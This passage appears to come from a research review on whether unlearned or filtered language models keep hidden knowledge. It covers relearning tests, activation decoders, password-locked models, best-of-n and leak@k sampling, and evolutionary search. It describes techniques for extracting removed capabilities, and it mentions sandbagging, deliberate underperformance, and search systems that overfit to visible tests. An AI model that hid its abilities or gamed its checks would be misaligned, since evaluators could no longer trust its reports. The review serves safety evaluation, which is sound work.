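To check that retraining wasn't teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger made up a list of names with random birth years. They retrained a model that had never seen the list on part of it and asked about the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not much above chance. This control covers only the invented birth years, so for the other datasets the argument depends on the chosen facts really being unrelated to one another.

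The test is not always positive. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried three unlearning methods, two of the methods left a recovery rate below 35%, which is close to guessing. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Many unlearning studies use freshly taught facts for convenience, and Deeb and Roger warn that such studies can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

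A negative result still doesn't prove that the facts are gone. The test works when the same mechanism hides all the facts, so that retraining on some of them also uncovers the others. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some would leave the rest hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to construct a difficult case by storing birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then training only the second half to conceal some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

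For a filtered model, a positive result on this test would mean the filter had let the information through, since the weights could not hold an arbitrary fact otherwise. The test doesn't work for skills, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a capability they can't test this way.

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, ran into this difficulty with Python. They wanted an artificial beginner for students to practise teaching, so they made a model with 7 billion weights unlearn Python concepts. Its accuracy on 730 test questions fell from about 85% to below 50% at the stronger settings. They then tried to restore its accuracy, either by training it on the correct answers to the unlearned questions or through a feedback loop. In the loop,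 one model graded the beginner's answers, another explained its mistakes, and the beginner trained on the explanations.

Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy. But the test questions covered the same concepts as the training questions, and the explanations contained information about Python, so the model may have recovered its earlier Python knowledge or learned it again from the explanations. Giving the same lessons to a model that had never learned Python would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

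### Retraining on unrelated text

Text about another subject can't teach a model the target domain, so if training on that text restores the model's knowledge of the domain, this is good evidence that the knowledge was hidden. In the clearest example, O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on Wikipedia and recovered knowledge in the circuit-broken model but not in the filtered ones.

Xu and colleagues compared several sources of retraining text. They first made Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 rounds, but more gently than in the run that destroyed the model. Its accuracy on the removed text again fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained it on varying amounts of text and measured its accuracy on the removed text.

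| Amount of retraining text, compared with the removed text | Retrained on the removed text | Retrained on text the model was meant to keep | Retrained on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text restored most of the accuracy, though far more of it was needed. The unlearning had damaged much more than its target, however. In a run with almost the same settings, the model's score on school maths problems fell from 39.6% to zero. Much of the recovery in the table may therefore be the damaged model regaining its general ability to read and write, so the recovery is weaker evidence than it looks that the knowledge was hidden. A model that had never seen those abstracts would still predict many of their words correctly, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many.

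The same damage explains why other attempts to recover the knowledge failed. Xu and colleagues tried rewording the inputs, a known jailbreak, five examples of the removed text in the prompt, and storing the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, while full retraining on the removed text reached 78.2%. A search that only varied the prompt would probably have found nothing in this model either. But no prompt can repair a model that has lost most of its abilities, so these failures don't show that hidden knowledge is generally hard to recover by prompting.

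Xu and colleagues also found a case where retraining on unrelated text barely helped. They used an unlearning method that changes only the most influential weights, which lowered accuracy on the removed text to 27.8%, and retraining raised it to just 31.5%. The model kept most of its other abilities, so general damage can't be the whole explanation. The researchers call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", which is sensible given how little they retrained. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the removed text was often enough to restore performance.

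### Reading the activations

The remaining test examines the model's internal activations. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, begin with a mathematical argument that a model's outputs can be free of unlearned information while its activations still contain it. The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector of activations, R, by a matrix, W, to give every possible next token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which stay the same if the same amount is added to every score.

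Suppose that a sensitive fact, S, shifts the activations along a direction v. If the shift adds the same amount to every score, it cancels out and the output doesn't reveal the fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove two bounds, assuming that the noise along v follows a bell curve:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Z is the next token and C is the text so far. μ is the average shift along v for each value of S, and ε measures how unequally a shift along v affects the scores. τ² is the variance of the noise, and N is entropy power, a measure of spread. If ε is zero, the output carries no information about the fact, no matter how much the activations contain.

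Researchers trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer of several unlearned models. The decoder learned from 80% of the questions about the removed material and was tested on the other 20%. One question asked for the year of a celebrity's stag party, which was 2005. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a decoder reading a layer near the end of each model produced 2005. Across three benchmarks, the decoders often recovered more of the removed material than appeared in the models' own answers.

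How much a decoder finds depends on its design. RMU did better than two other unlearning methods on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and earlier researchers using a simple linear classifier had found little in its activations. But Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoder, which writes out full answers, recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from models trained with the other two methods. A decoder that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

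A decoder can also make a model appear to retain more knowledge than it does, because training the decoder may teach it some of the answers. One of the benchmarks has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. Unless the researchers split the questions by author, the decoder would have trained on other facts about the authors it was tested on. Running the decoder on a model that never learned about these authors would check for this.

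Plantinga and colleagues' speech study shows why this check is needed. They compared how similarly different models represented German recordings, on a scale where 0% is the similarity of two models trained on different languages. The model that had lost its German scored 8.3%, while the model that had started with English and had never been trained on German scored 6.3%. The margins of error overlap, so these scores are not clear evidence that a trace of German remained. Only the relearning experiment showed that early training on German had a distinct effect.

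Reisizadeh and colleagues then designed an unlearning method that penalises whatever their decoder can read. They compared it with an earlier method designed to resist relearning, using a benchmark that scores how well a model can reproduce news articles it was made to unlearn. Both unlearned models scored below 1 at first. After brief retraining on a small part of the removed text, the new method's model scored 26.8 and the earlier method's scored 41.3, compared with 56.3 for the original model. So even a model trained to leave nothing the decoder could read recovered a good deal of its ability to reproduce the articles.

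### Skills locked behind a password

With unlearned models, researchers have to infer whether the knowledge survived. Greenblatt and colleagues instead built models that they knew had a hidden skill. They fine-tuned a capable model to do its best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the full skill without the password. Because the skill is known to be there, researchers can use these password-locked models to measure how well an elicitation method works and how often it misses the skill.

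On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries less information. Demonstrations in one area also unlocked others, even when each area had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but well short of its own full ability, however many demonstrations it got. An evaluator who uses weak demonstrations could therefore badly underestimate a model.

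Greenblatt and colleagues also tried elicitation using only scores. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round, a scorer marked each right or wrong, and the model trained on 64 of the best. After 50 rounds, it had recovered most of its hidden coding ability. The 32,000 right-or-wrong marks carry at most 32,000 bits, or four kilobytes, which is far too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

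The loop did much worse when the locked model started from very poor answers. For the maths problems, the researchers had trained it to imitate a small model that was very bad at them, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. In an extreme case, they locked a model so that it produced random tokens without the password, and reinforcement learning made no progress, although the full skill was still in the weights and the scorer made no mistakes.

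This result limits what we can learn from a failed search on a filtered model. If reinforcement learning doesn't restore medical knowledge, the knowledge may be absent, or the model may never have produced an answer good enough for training to reinforce. A few good demonstrations would help distinguish these two cases. If one worked example restored performance across a broad range of medical questions, it would be unlikely to have taught the model all the knowledge involved.

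Most of these models had learned to hide their skills in a short round of fine-tuning, which might make the hiding unusually shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards, though they still needed few demonstrations overall.

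Real hidden skills may be harder to bring out than those in password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locked models had been trained specifically to perform well with the password, so the skill was easy to reach. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, because of their own goals or reasoning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a tougher test case, a password-locked model with circuit breaking added so that its internal activations change along with its answers when the password is missing.

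### Copying the outputs into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues found a way to bring hidden knowledge much closer to being absent. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the outputs of an unlearned model. This is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. The new model kept the skills they wanted it to keep. When they trained it on the removed material, it relearned far more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases about as slowly as a filtered model.

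The likely reason is that the new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, which no longer show the Korean still hidden in the old weights. This is some of the best evidence that fast relearning after unlearning draws on leftover knowledge, because the two models behave alike but only the unlearned model has weights that were once trained on Korean.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They mixed its weights, θ, with random noise, N:

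θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

A larger α destroys more of the old weights, and β sets the scale of the noise. More damage slowed relearning but took more compute to repair. At the strongest settings, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a perfectly filtered model, with 60–80% of the compute. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to sort all of it.

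The method did less well on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it to hazardous knowledge in Google's pretrained Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights. Relearning became slower, but the model's score on a general exam fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of its pretraining data.

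Lee and colleagues' experiments also suggest that only some kinds of search could use hidden knowledge. If two models give the same answers with the same probabilities, best-of-n will work equally well on both, whatever their weights contain. The bilingual model's hidden Korean would help only a search that changes the weights or finds prompts on which the two models behave differently. Such prompts may exist, because Lee and colleagues matched the models only on ordinary English and Korean text. They restored the Korean by training on Korean text, so it remains unclear whether scores alone could have restored it.

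## Repeated sampling and best-of-n selection

Because best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, it can only return an answer that the model would sometimes have produced anyway.

Best-of-n works because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the software instead takes the most probable token every time, a method called greedy decoding, all n answers are identical and selecting among them has no benefit.

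### How far n tries can go

Suppose that a single answer to some question is right with probability p, which is the model's coverage for that question. One answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, k answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a filtered medical model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries, a thousand samples will include a right answer about 63% of the time, because 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37. Getting to 95% takes about 3,000 samples. If another model gives the right answer once in a billion tries, a thousand samples will include one about one time in a million, and getting to 95% takes about three billion samples. Asking each model the question once would almost certainly show no difference between the two.

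Selection can raise the chance of any particular kind of answer at most n-fold. The search returns one of its n draws, so it can return a right answer only if at least one draw is right. If each draw is right with probability p, the chance of that is at most n times p, which is zero when p is zero. This limit holds for any scorer, even a panel of expert physicians.

Researchers often describe how far selection shifts a model's answers on average using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that the search might return, they take the logarithm of the factor by which selection made that answer more probable, and then average over the answers the search returns. Many papers had given the result as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound:

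KL(best-of-n ‖ model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For a thousand samples, the bound is 5.9, and e^5.9 is about 370. Selection can make one answer up to 1,000 times more probable, but the typical boost (the geometric mean) is at most about 370-fold. The true divergence can be much smaller than the bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the scorer gives 1 the higher score. Selection can at most double the probability of a 1, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the bound grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The bound is nearly exact when every answer is very improbable, as with long texts.

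Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n answers beats a fresh answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For a hundred samples that limit is 99%, and a win rate that high could make a search look far more successful than it is. If everything a filtered model writes about bone cysts is nonsense, the best of a hundred answers is still nonsense, even if raters prefer it to almost any other answer from that model.

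### When the scorer accepts wrong answers

A search achieves pass@k only if its scorer always recognises a right answer. With a scorer that rates answers at random, the search is right with probability p, however many samples it draws. Most real scorers fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a scorer accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the search draws samples until the scorer accepts one. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

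p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more of them can't make the search more accurate. If p is one in 1,000 and the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, the search returns a right answer only 9% of the time. For the search to be right half the time, the scorer would have to accept only about one bad answer in 1,000. Filtering that removes more of a capability lowers p, so the scorer has to be more reliable to reach the same accuracy.

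Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass a benchmark's standard tests. They had models of varying ability write many programs for each of a set of short programming tasks, usually at least 200 per task on one of the two benchmarks. They then ran the programs that passed the standard tests through a much more thorough set of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs were wrong. Some weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

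When the researchers also penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model and a high penalty, it could be zero. Most of the gap between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help narrow it. But a filtered model is weak in the target domain by design, so searching with it will probably produce many wrong answers that look right.

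The problem is worse without an automatic test. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights answer 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of difficult maths problems, 10,000 times each. A hundred samples included at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems, and 10,000 samples did so for 98.44%. They then chose an answer without the answer key, by majority vote, by a reward model's rating, or by a combination of the two. The best of these methods solved 40.50% of the problems with 100 samples and only 41.41% with 10,000. A majority vote misses rare right answers because wrong answers that appear more often win the vote.

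### How success grows with the number of samples

*Large Language Monkeys* established repeated sampling as a research topic by showing how much weak models gain from it. The gains were very uneven at 10,000 samples per problem.

| Model | Task | Solved with one answer | Solved by at least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% |
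| Pythia, 160 million weights | MATH | 0.27% | 57% |
| Pythia, eight sizes up to 12 billion weights | Competitive programming | 0% | 0% |

Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed at programming because their training data contained less code than the other models' did. If so, the data was in effect partially filtered by accident, and 10,000 attempts per problem didn't make up for the missing code. Much of the 57% on MATH turned out to be luck, so it isn't strong evidence that repeated sampling can make up for missing data.

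To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw more than k answers. They draw N, count the C correct ones, and calculate what fraction of all possible groups of k answers contains at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

If one of 1,000 sampled answers is correct, a random group of 100 of them contains it 10% of the time. Researchers average this probability over all the problems in a benchmark.

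These averages improve much more slowly with extra attempts than the success rate on a single problem does. On a single problem, each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p. With p at 10%, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and about 0.003% after a hundred. Across a benchmark, the negative logarithm of the average success rate roughly follows a power law. It falls in proportion to k^−b, where b is a constant that depends on the model and the benchmark, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks it by about the same factor.

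Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slow improvement by differences in difficulty between problems. The search soon solves the easy problems, and after that the average depends on the few problems where p is tiny. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth of the failures. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). They also found in the Pythia data on MATH that success on each problem approached certainty exponentially.

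Others have tried to explain where the hard problems come from. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived similar curves from a statistical model of memorisation. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a simplified linear model in which training reduces the number of very hard cases. Filtering should have the opposite effect in the target domain, leaving more questions where p is close to zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the likely result: sampling mostly repeats the failures of a model that is too weak, and extra attempts help most at medium skill.

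The power law can be extrapolated from a small number of samples only if every question has some chance of success. If a filter leaves a fifth of the questions with practically no chance, the average success rate will level off at 80%, however long the search continues. A thousand samples per question can't distinguish a chance of one in a million from no chance at all. Schaeffer and colleagues handle such questions by fitting a smooth distribution to all the success rates, which can predict the exponent with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. On a filtered model, that method would assume that the questions with no successes follow the same distribution as the others, which is the point in question.

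### Leak@k: unlearned models under repeated sampling

Researchers usually test unlearned models with greedy decoding, so each question gets one answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such tests can miss. The main experiment used a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, trained on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers compared several methods for making it unlearn 20 of the authors. The control was a model trained only on the other 180.

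They drew 200 answers to each of 400 questions about the 20 authors and used a language classifier to check whether each answer contained the correct information. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer out of k. Because the classifier labels each answer either right or wrong, leak@k here equals pass@k averaged over the questions.

| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
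| Unlearned with GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |

BLUR-NPO looks very good on a single-answer test but much worse under repeated sampling. With greedy decoding, its model revealed 9.5% of the answers, close to the 8.3% for the model that had never trained on those authors. With 128 samples, it revealed more than half. On a second benchmark, which uses BBC news articles and scores word overlap with the right answer, going from one sample to 128 raised BLUR-NPO's score from 0.12 to 0.79 and NPO's from 0.23 to 0.94.

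Averaging over many samples can also hide the problem. For one unlearned model, greedy decoding leaked 19% of the answers about the invented authors, and random sampling leaked 20.5% on average. The two rates are close because two opposite changes almost cancelled out. Under random sampling, the questions that had looked safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while the questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

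Reisizadeh and colleagues traced some of the leaks to a single improbable token. One question asked for the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model assigned the digit 4 a probability of only 18%. Once the 4 was sampled, the model assigned the 5 a probability of 64%, and the probability rose to 86% by the final digits. Greedy decoding would have chosen a different token in place of the 4 and never produced the price.

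Leakage about the invented authors barely grew with k when the model sampled only from the few most probable tokens. A company that runs its own model can enforce this restriction, but anyone who has the weights can remove it.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also used random sampling to recover answers from unlearned models. Across six unlearning methods, sampling recovered an average of 33.8% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 15.3% of those about the Harry Potter books. For the news articles, the rate ranged from 4.8% to 66.7% depending on the method. A later benchmark by Qian and colleagues uses random sampling as one of its three standard recovery tests.

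### Lucky answers that look like recovered knowledge

The other rows of the leak@k table should be read against the last one, where a model that had never trained on the 20 authors was still scored as producing the correct information for 62.2% of the questions in 128 tries. The authors are fictional, so the model can't have leaked facts about them. It must have guessed the answers, or the classifier must have accepted wrong ones.

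With 128 tries, a model can easily guess a right answer or get a wrong one past the classifier. Many of the questions ask for something like an author's genre, which has a limited number of possible answers. The news questions can also be guessed. One asks for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666, and a model that hadn't trained on the article produced the right answer, 669, within 64 tries. If the classifier wrongly accepted just 0.5% of bad answers, it would accept at least one in 47% of batches of 128 bad answers.

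Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, found the same problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. Answers to MATH problems are often small whole numbers. For every problem, the researchers guessed the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set, without reading the problems. With enough guesses, this did better than every Pythia model. They then read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right final answer, and in nine of them the reasoning was wrong. In one of the nine, a problem about two cyclists, the model made up a few numbers and happened to reach the correct answer of 5 miles.

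This explains most of the contrast between Pythia's 57% on MATH and its zero on programming, since a model can guess a small number but practically never a working program. Better models do more than guess. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers that the 8-billion-weight Llama model gave to easier maths problems and found that over 90% were properly reasoned. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that right answers with wrong reasoning persist as the number of samples grows, and are more common on harder benchmarks. Such answers are most likely on problems beyond a model's ability, which for a filtered model means problems in the target domain.

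Yona and colleagues correct for guessing by measuring how much of the remaining room for improvement a model fills:

corrected score = (observed − guessing) / (1 − guessing)

With 1,000 guesses per problem, their list solved 73% of the MATH problems, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights solved 97%. The corrected score is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 89%, so the model clearly had some mathematical ability. But ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list solved 91%, so most of its advantage over the list came from its first ten samples.

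The same correction works for leak@k, using the model that never trained on the 20 authors to measure guessing. At 128 samples, the corrected score is 70% for the model before unlearning, 56% for GradDiff and 33% for NPO. NPO's corrected score with one sample is only 4%, so repeated sampling uncovered knowledge that a single answer mostly missed. But BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below zero, so their high leak@128 figures give no evidence that they know more about the authors than a model that never trained on them.

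A score below zero doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, either. RULE's model gave correct information for 4.1% of questions in 128 tries, far less often than a model without the knowledge would by guessing. It couldn't avoid the right answers so consistently without having learned, in some sense, what they are. This is plausible because the method repeatedly samples the model, picks out the answers that leak information, and trains the model not to give them. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the information would still be in the weights.

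Multiple-choice exams are the worst case. Suppose a filtered model takes a medical exam with 1,000 four-option questions, gets ten tries at each, and finds the right option at least once on 95% of them. Random guessing would achieve 1 − 0.75^10, or 94.4%. The corrected score is (0.950 − 0.944)/(1 − 0.944), or about 11%, which seems to suggest a little medical knowledge. But with 1,000 questions, the observed 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which the correction magnifies to about 13 points, so the 11% is within sampling error.

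Counting a multiple-choice question as solved if any of ten tries is right makes the exam much less sensitive than scoring a single try per question, which would give the corrected score a standard error of only about 2 points. It is better to use the extra samples to measure how often the model picks each option, and whether it picks the right one more often than a model that never learned the subject.

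### What best-of-n could show about a filtered model

No published study appears to have drawn hundreds or thousands of answers per question from a filtered model and reported how success grows with the number of answers. The exams and prediction tests that Rathi and Radford, and separately O'Brien and colleagues, gave their filtered models don't measure this. The closest evidence comes from models that were not filtered in the usual sense: the Pythia models that couldn't program, and the model that never read about 20 invented authors.

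A good experiment would use a domain where answers are long and a program can check them. For example, researchers could remove every sorting algorithm from a model's training data, then have the trained model write 10,000 sorting programs and run each through thorough tests. A program that passed would be very unlikely to be a lucky guess, so either the filter missed some sorting code or the model worked out how to sort from the other code in its training data. The number of samples needed to get a passing program would also measure how much sampling the recovery took.

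If none of the 10,000 programs worked, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, because the 95% upper confidence limit after N tries with no successes is about 3/N. An attacker who drew a million samples might therefore still get 300 working programs. The failure would also be weak evidence about what the weights contain, since Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models kept their full skill while imitating a much weaker model.

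Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can measure much smaller values of p without sampling. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, wanted to know how many tries it takes to make a model reproduce a passage from its training data. They fed the passage through the model once, read off the probability of each token in turn, and multiplied them to get p. To produce the passage at least once with probability P, a user then needs

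n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

In one case, greedy decoding did not produce the passage, but the passage's calculated probability was 16.2%, so a user would need about six samples on average to get it. Hayes and colleagues checked the method against 1,000 actual samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched.

The calculation also shows that long answers quickly become impractical to sample as the probability of each token falls. If a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5%, and a couple of hundred samples should produce it. At 50% per token, the probability is about one in a quadrillion. A filter therefore doesn't have to make any single word very improbable to prevent best-of-n from finding a long answer. But the calculation can underestimate the chance of getting a right answer, because there can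 be many ways to word it, and the probability of one wording may be a tiny part of the total.

With a trustworthy upper limit on p, the probability that a single sample succeeds, a developer could claim that best-of-n search succeeds with a probability of at most n times that limit, however good the scorer is. The claim covers independent answers from one version of the model to one fixed prompt, so it doesn't cover further training or a better prompt.

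It also doesn't cover a search that builds on its earlier attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. A complete answer is then right once in ten billion tries. But if the scorer can check each step separately, the search can keep every correct step and continue from there, and needs about a hundred single-step tries in all.

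## Evolutionary search over prompts, programs and images

Evolutionary search varies candidates, scores them, and starts the next round from the best ones. It can find solutions far better than the model's first attempts, but only if a series of small improvements leads to them.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used this cycle in FunSearch, a system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of grid points in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the grid has three positions along each dimension, for a total of 6,561 points. The researchers wrote a short program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The search only had to produce the function that assigns the priorities.

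In each round, FunSearch put two of the better functions so far into a prompt, the worse one first, and had a language model write the next in the series. The scorer ran the new function and counted the points in the resulting set. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it cleared out the weaker half of the populations and restarted each of them from a top program in the stronger half. The model's weights did not change. With on the order of a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size.

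### Why partial credit matters

Suppose an answer consists of ten choices with ten options each, like the code of a ten-digit lock. The search may need ten billion tries if the scorer judges only the whole combination, but at most 100 if it marks each choice separately. At a thousand tries a second, the first search could take about four months and the second at most a tenth of a second.

The search also works if the scorer gives only a total out of ten, without identifying which choices are right. It can change one choice at a time and check whether the total rises or falls, which again takes at most 100 tries. The number of tries depends mainly on b, the number of choices that must be right together before the score changes. The search needs at most (10/b) × 10^b tries.

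| Choices that must be right together | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion |

Partial credit makes each rating more informative, but the search still needs the same amount of information in total. Singling out one of ten billion combinations takes log₂(10^10), or about 33.2 bits, so a search that gets only yes-or-no ratings needs at least 34 of them to be sure of the answer. An all-or-nothing scorer almost always returns "no", so each of its ratings carries only a few billionths of a bit on average. With partial credit, a yes-or-no rating of one option out of ten carries about half a bit.

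All 33 bits come from the scorer, because whoever set the lock already knew the code. A model with relevant knowledge needs fewer bits from the scorer. If training has narrowed each choice from ten options to two, ten bits are enough, and the model can find the answer within 1,024 tries even with an all-or-nothing scorer. Filtering leaves the model with more options to try at each step.

Results from real searches are consistent with this. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch works best when the score measures the size of an improvement, and that it is poorly suited to proving theorems because it is unclear how to grade a partial proof. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, to look for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. The search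 was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with a count of touching cylinders. The distance score improves as cylinders get closer, while the count changes only when two of them meet.

A finely graded score also gives the search more to exploit. In some AlphaEvolve experiments, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the scorer checked only certain points, and the search found functions that passed the check but were not positive everywhere. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, rescored programs from four search systems on hidden tests for programming contests. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of their problems. In one contest, a system's score on the visible tests rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

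### Reinventing twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, came closest to testing whether a search can rebuild a removed skill. They chose 20 classic algorithms, including Euclid's for finding greatest common divisors and Dijkstra's for finding shortest routes. Pretraining a model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so they made three existing models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, unlearn one algorithm at a time by rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about it.

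Each model then received programming problems that it could solve within the time limit only with the missing algorithm or an equally fast one. The model could run code before submitting a program. If the program failed the tests, a second copy of the unlearned model commented on what had gone wrong, and the first copy tried again. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm.

Without hints, all three models failed to recover the same 9 of the 20 algorithms, although for each of the nine, at least one of the original models could solve the problems. Difficulty explains much of the pattern. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rates as easier, and none recovered any of the six that it rates as harder. The models may still be able to recover the nine occasionally, because 128 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 2% per trial.

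The researchers varied the feedback and the hints for one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

| Hint | Feedback after a failed program | Average success rate | Algorithms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20.5% | 10 of 20 |
| None | From the unlearned model itself | 30.1% | 10 of 20 |
| None | From a stronger model | 36.6% | 10 of 20 |
| General idea | From the unlearned model itself | 38.8% | 13 of 20 |
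| Step-by-step explanation | From the unlearned model itself | 72.5% | 20 of 20 |

Feedback made the models succeed more often but did not help them recover any additional algorithms. It kept them working after failures; without it, they wrote less after each one, and some gave up or blamed the testing software. But in 128 trials with feedback from itself, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved each of its ten recoverable algorithms at least once on the first submission. Later revisions only repaired attempts that had started in a promising direction. Zhao and colleagues suspect that success depends mostly on that starting direction, and that running more trials would recover more new algorithms than allowing more revisions.

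The missing ideas resemble a group of choices that must all be right together. Strassen's algorithm, one of the nine, multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight by first adding and subtracting entries in a particular pattern. A program that gets six of the seven products right fails the test, as does one that gets none right. Comments on the failed program won't help much unless whoever writes them knows the pattern.

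Hints give the model part of the idea, and a sentence or so about the general approach was enough for three more algorithms. The step-by-step explanation essentially gives the model the algorithm in words, so the last row of the table mainly shows that unlearning left the model's programming skill intact.

The models were small by current standards, and unlearning is a poor substitute for filtering because it could make the recovery rates too high or too low. Leftover knowledge may have helped the models, so Zhao and colleagues treat the rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent. But training a model not to reveal an idea may also stop it from using the idea. Moore's voting algorithm, which finds the majority item in a list with one counter and a few lines of code, was among the nine failures, although two of the three models recovered Huffman coding, a more complicated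 method of compressing data, in over 90% of trials.

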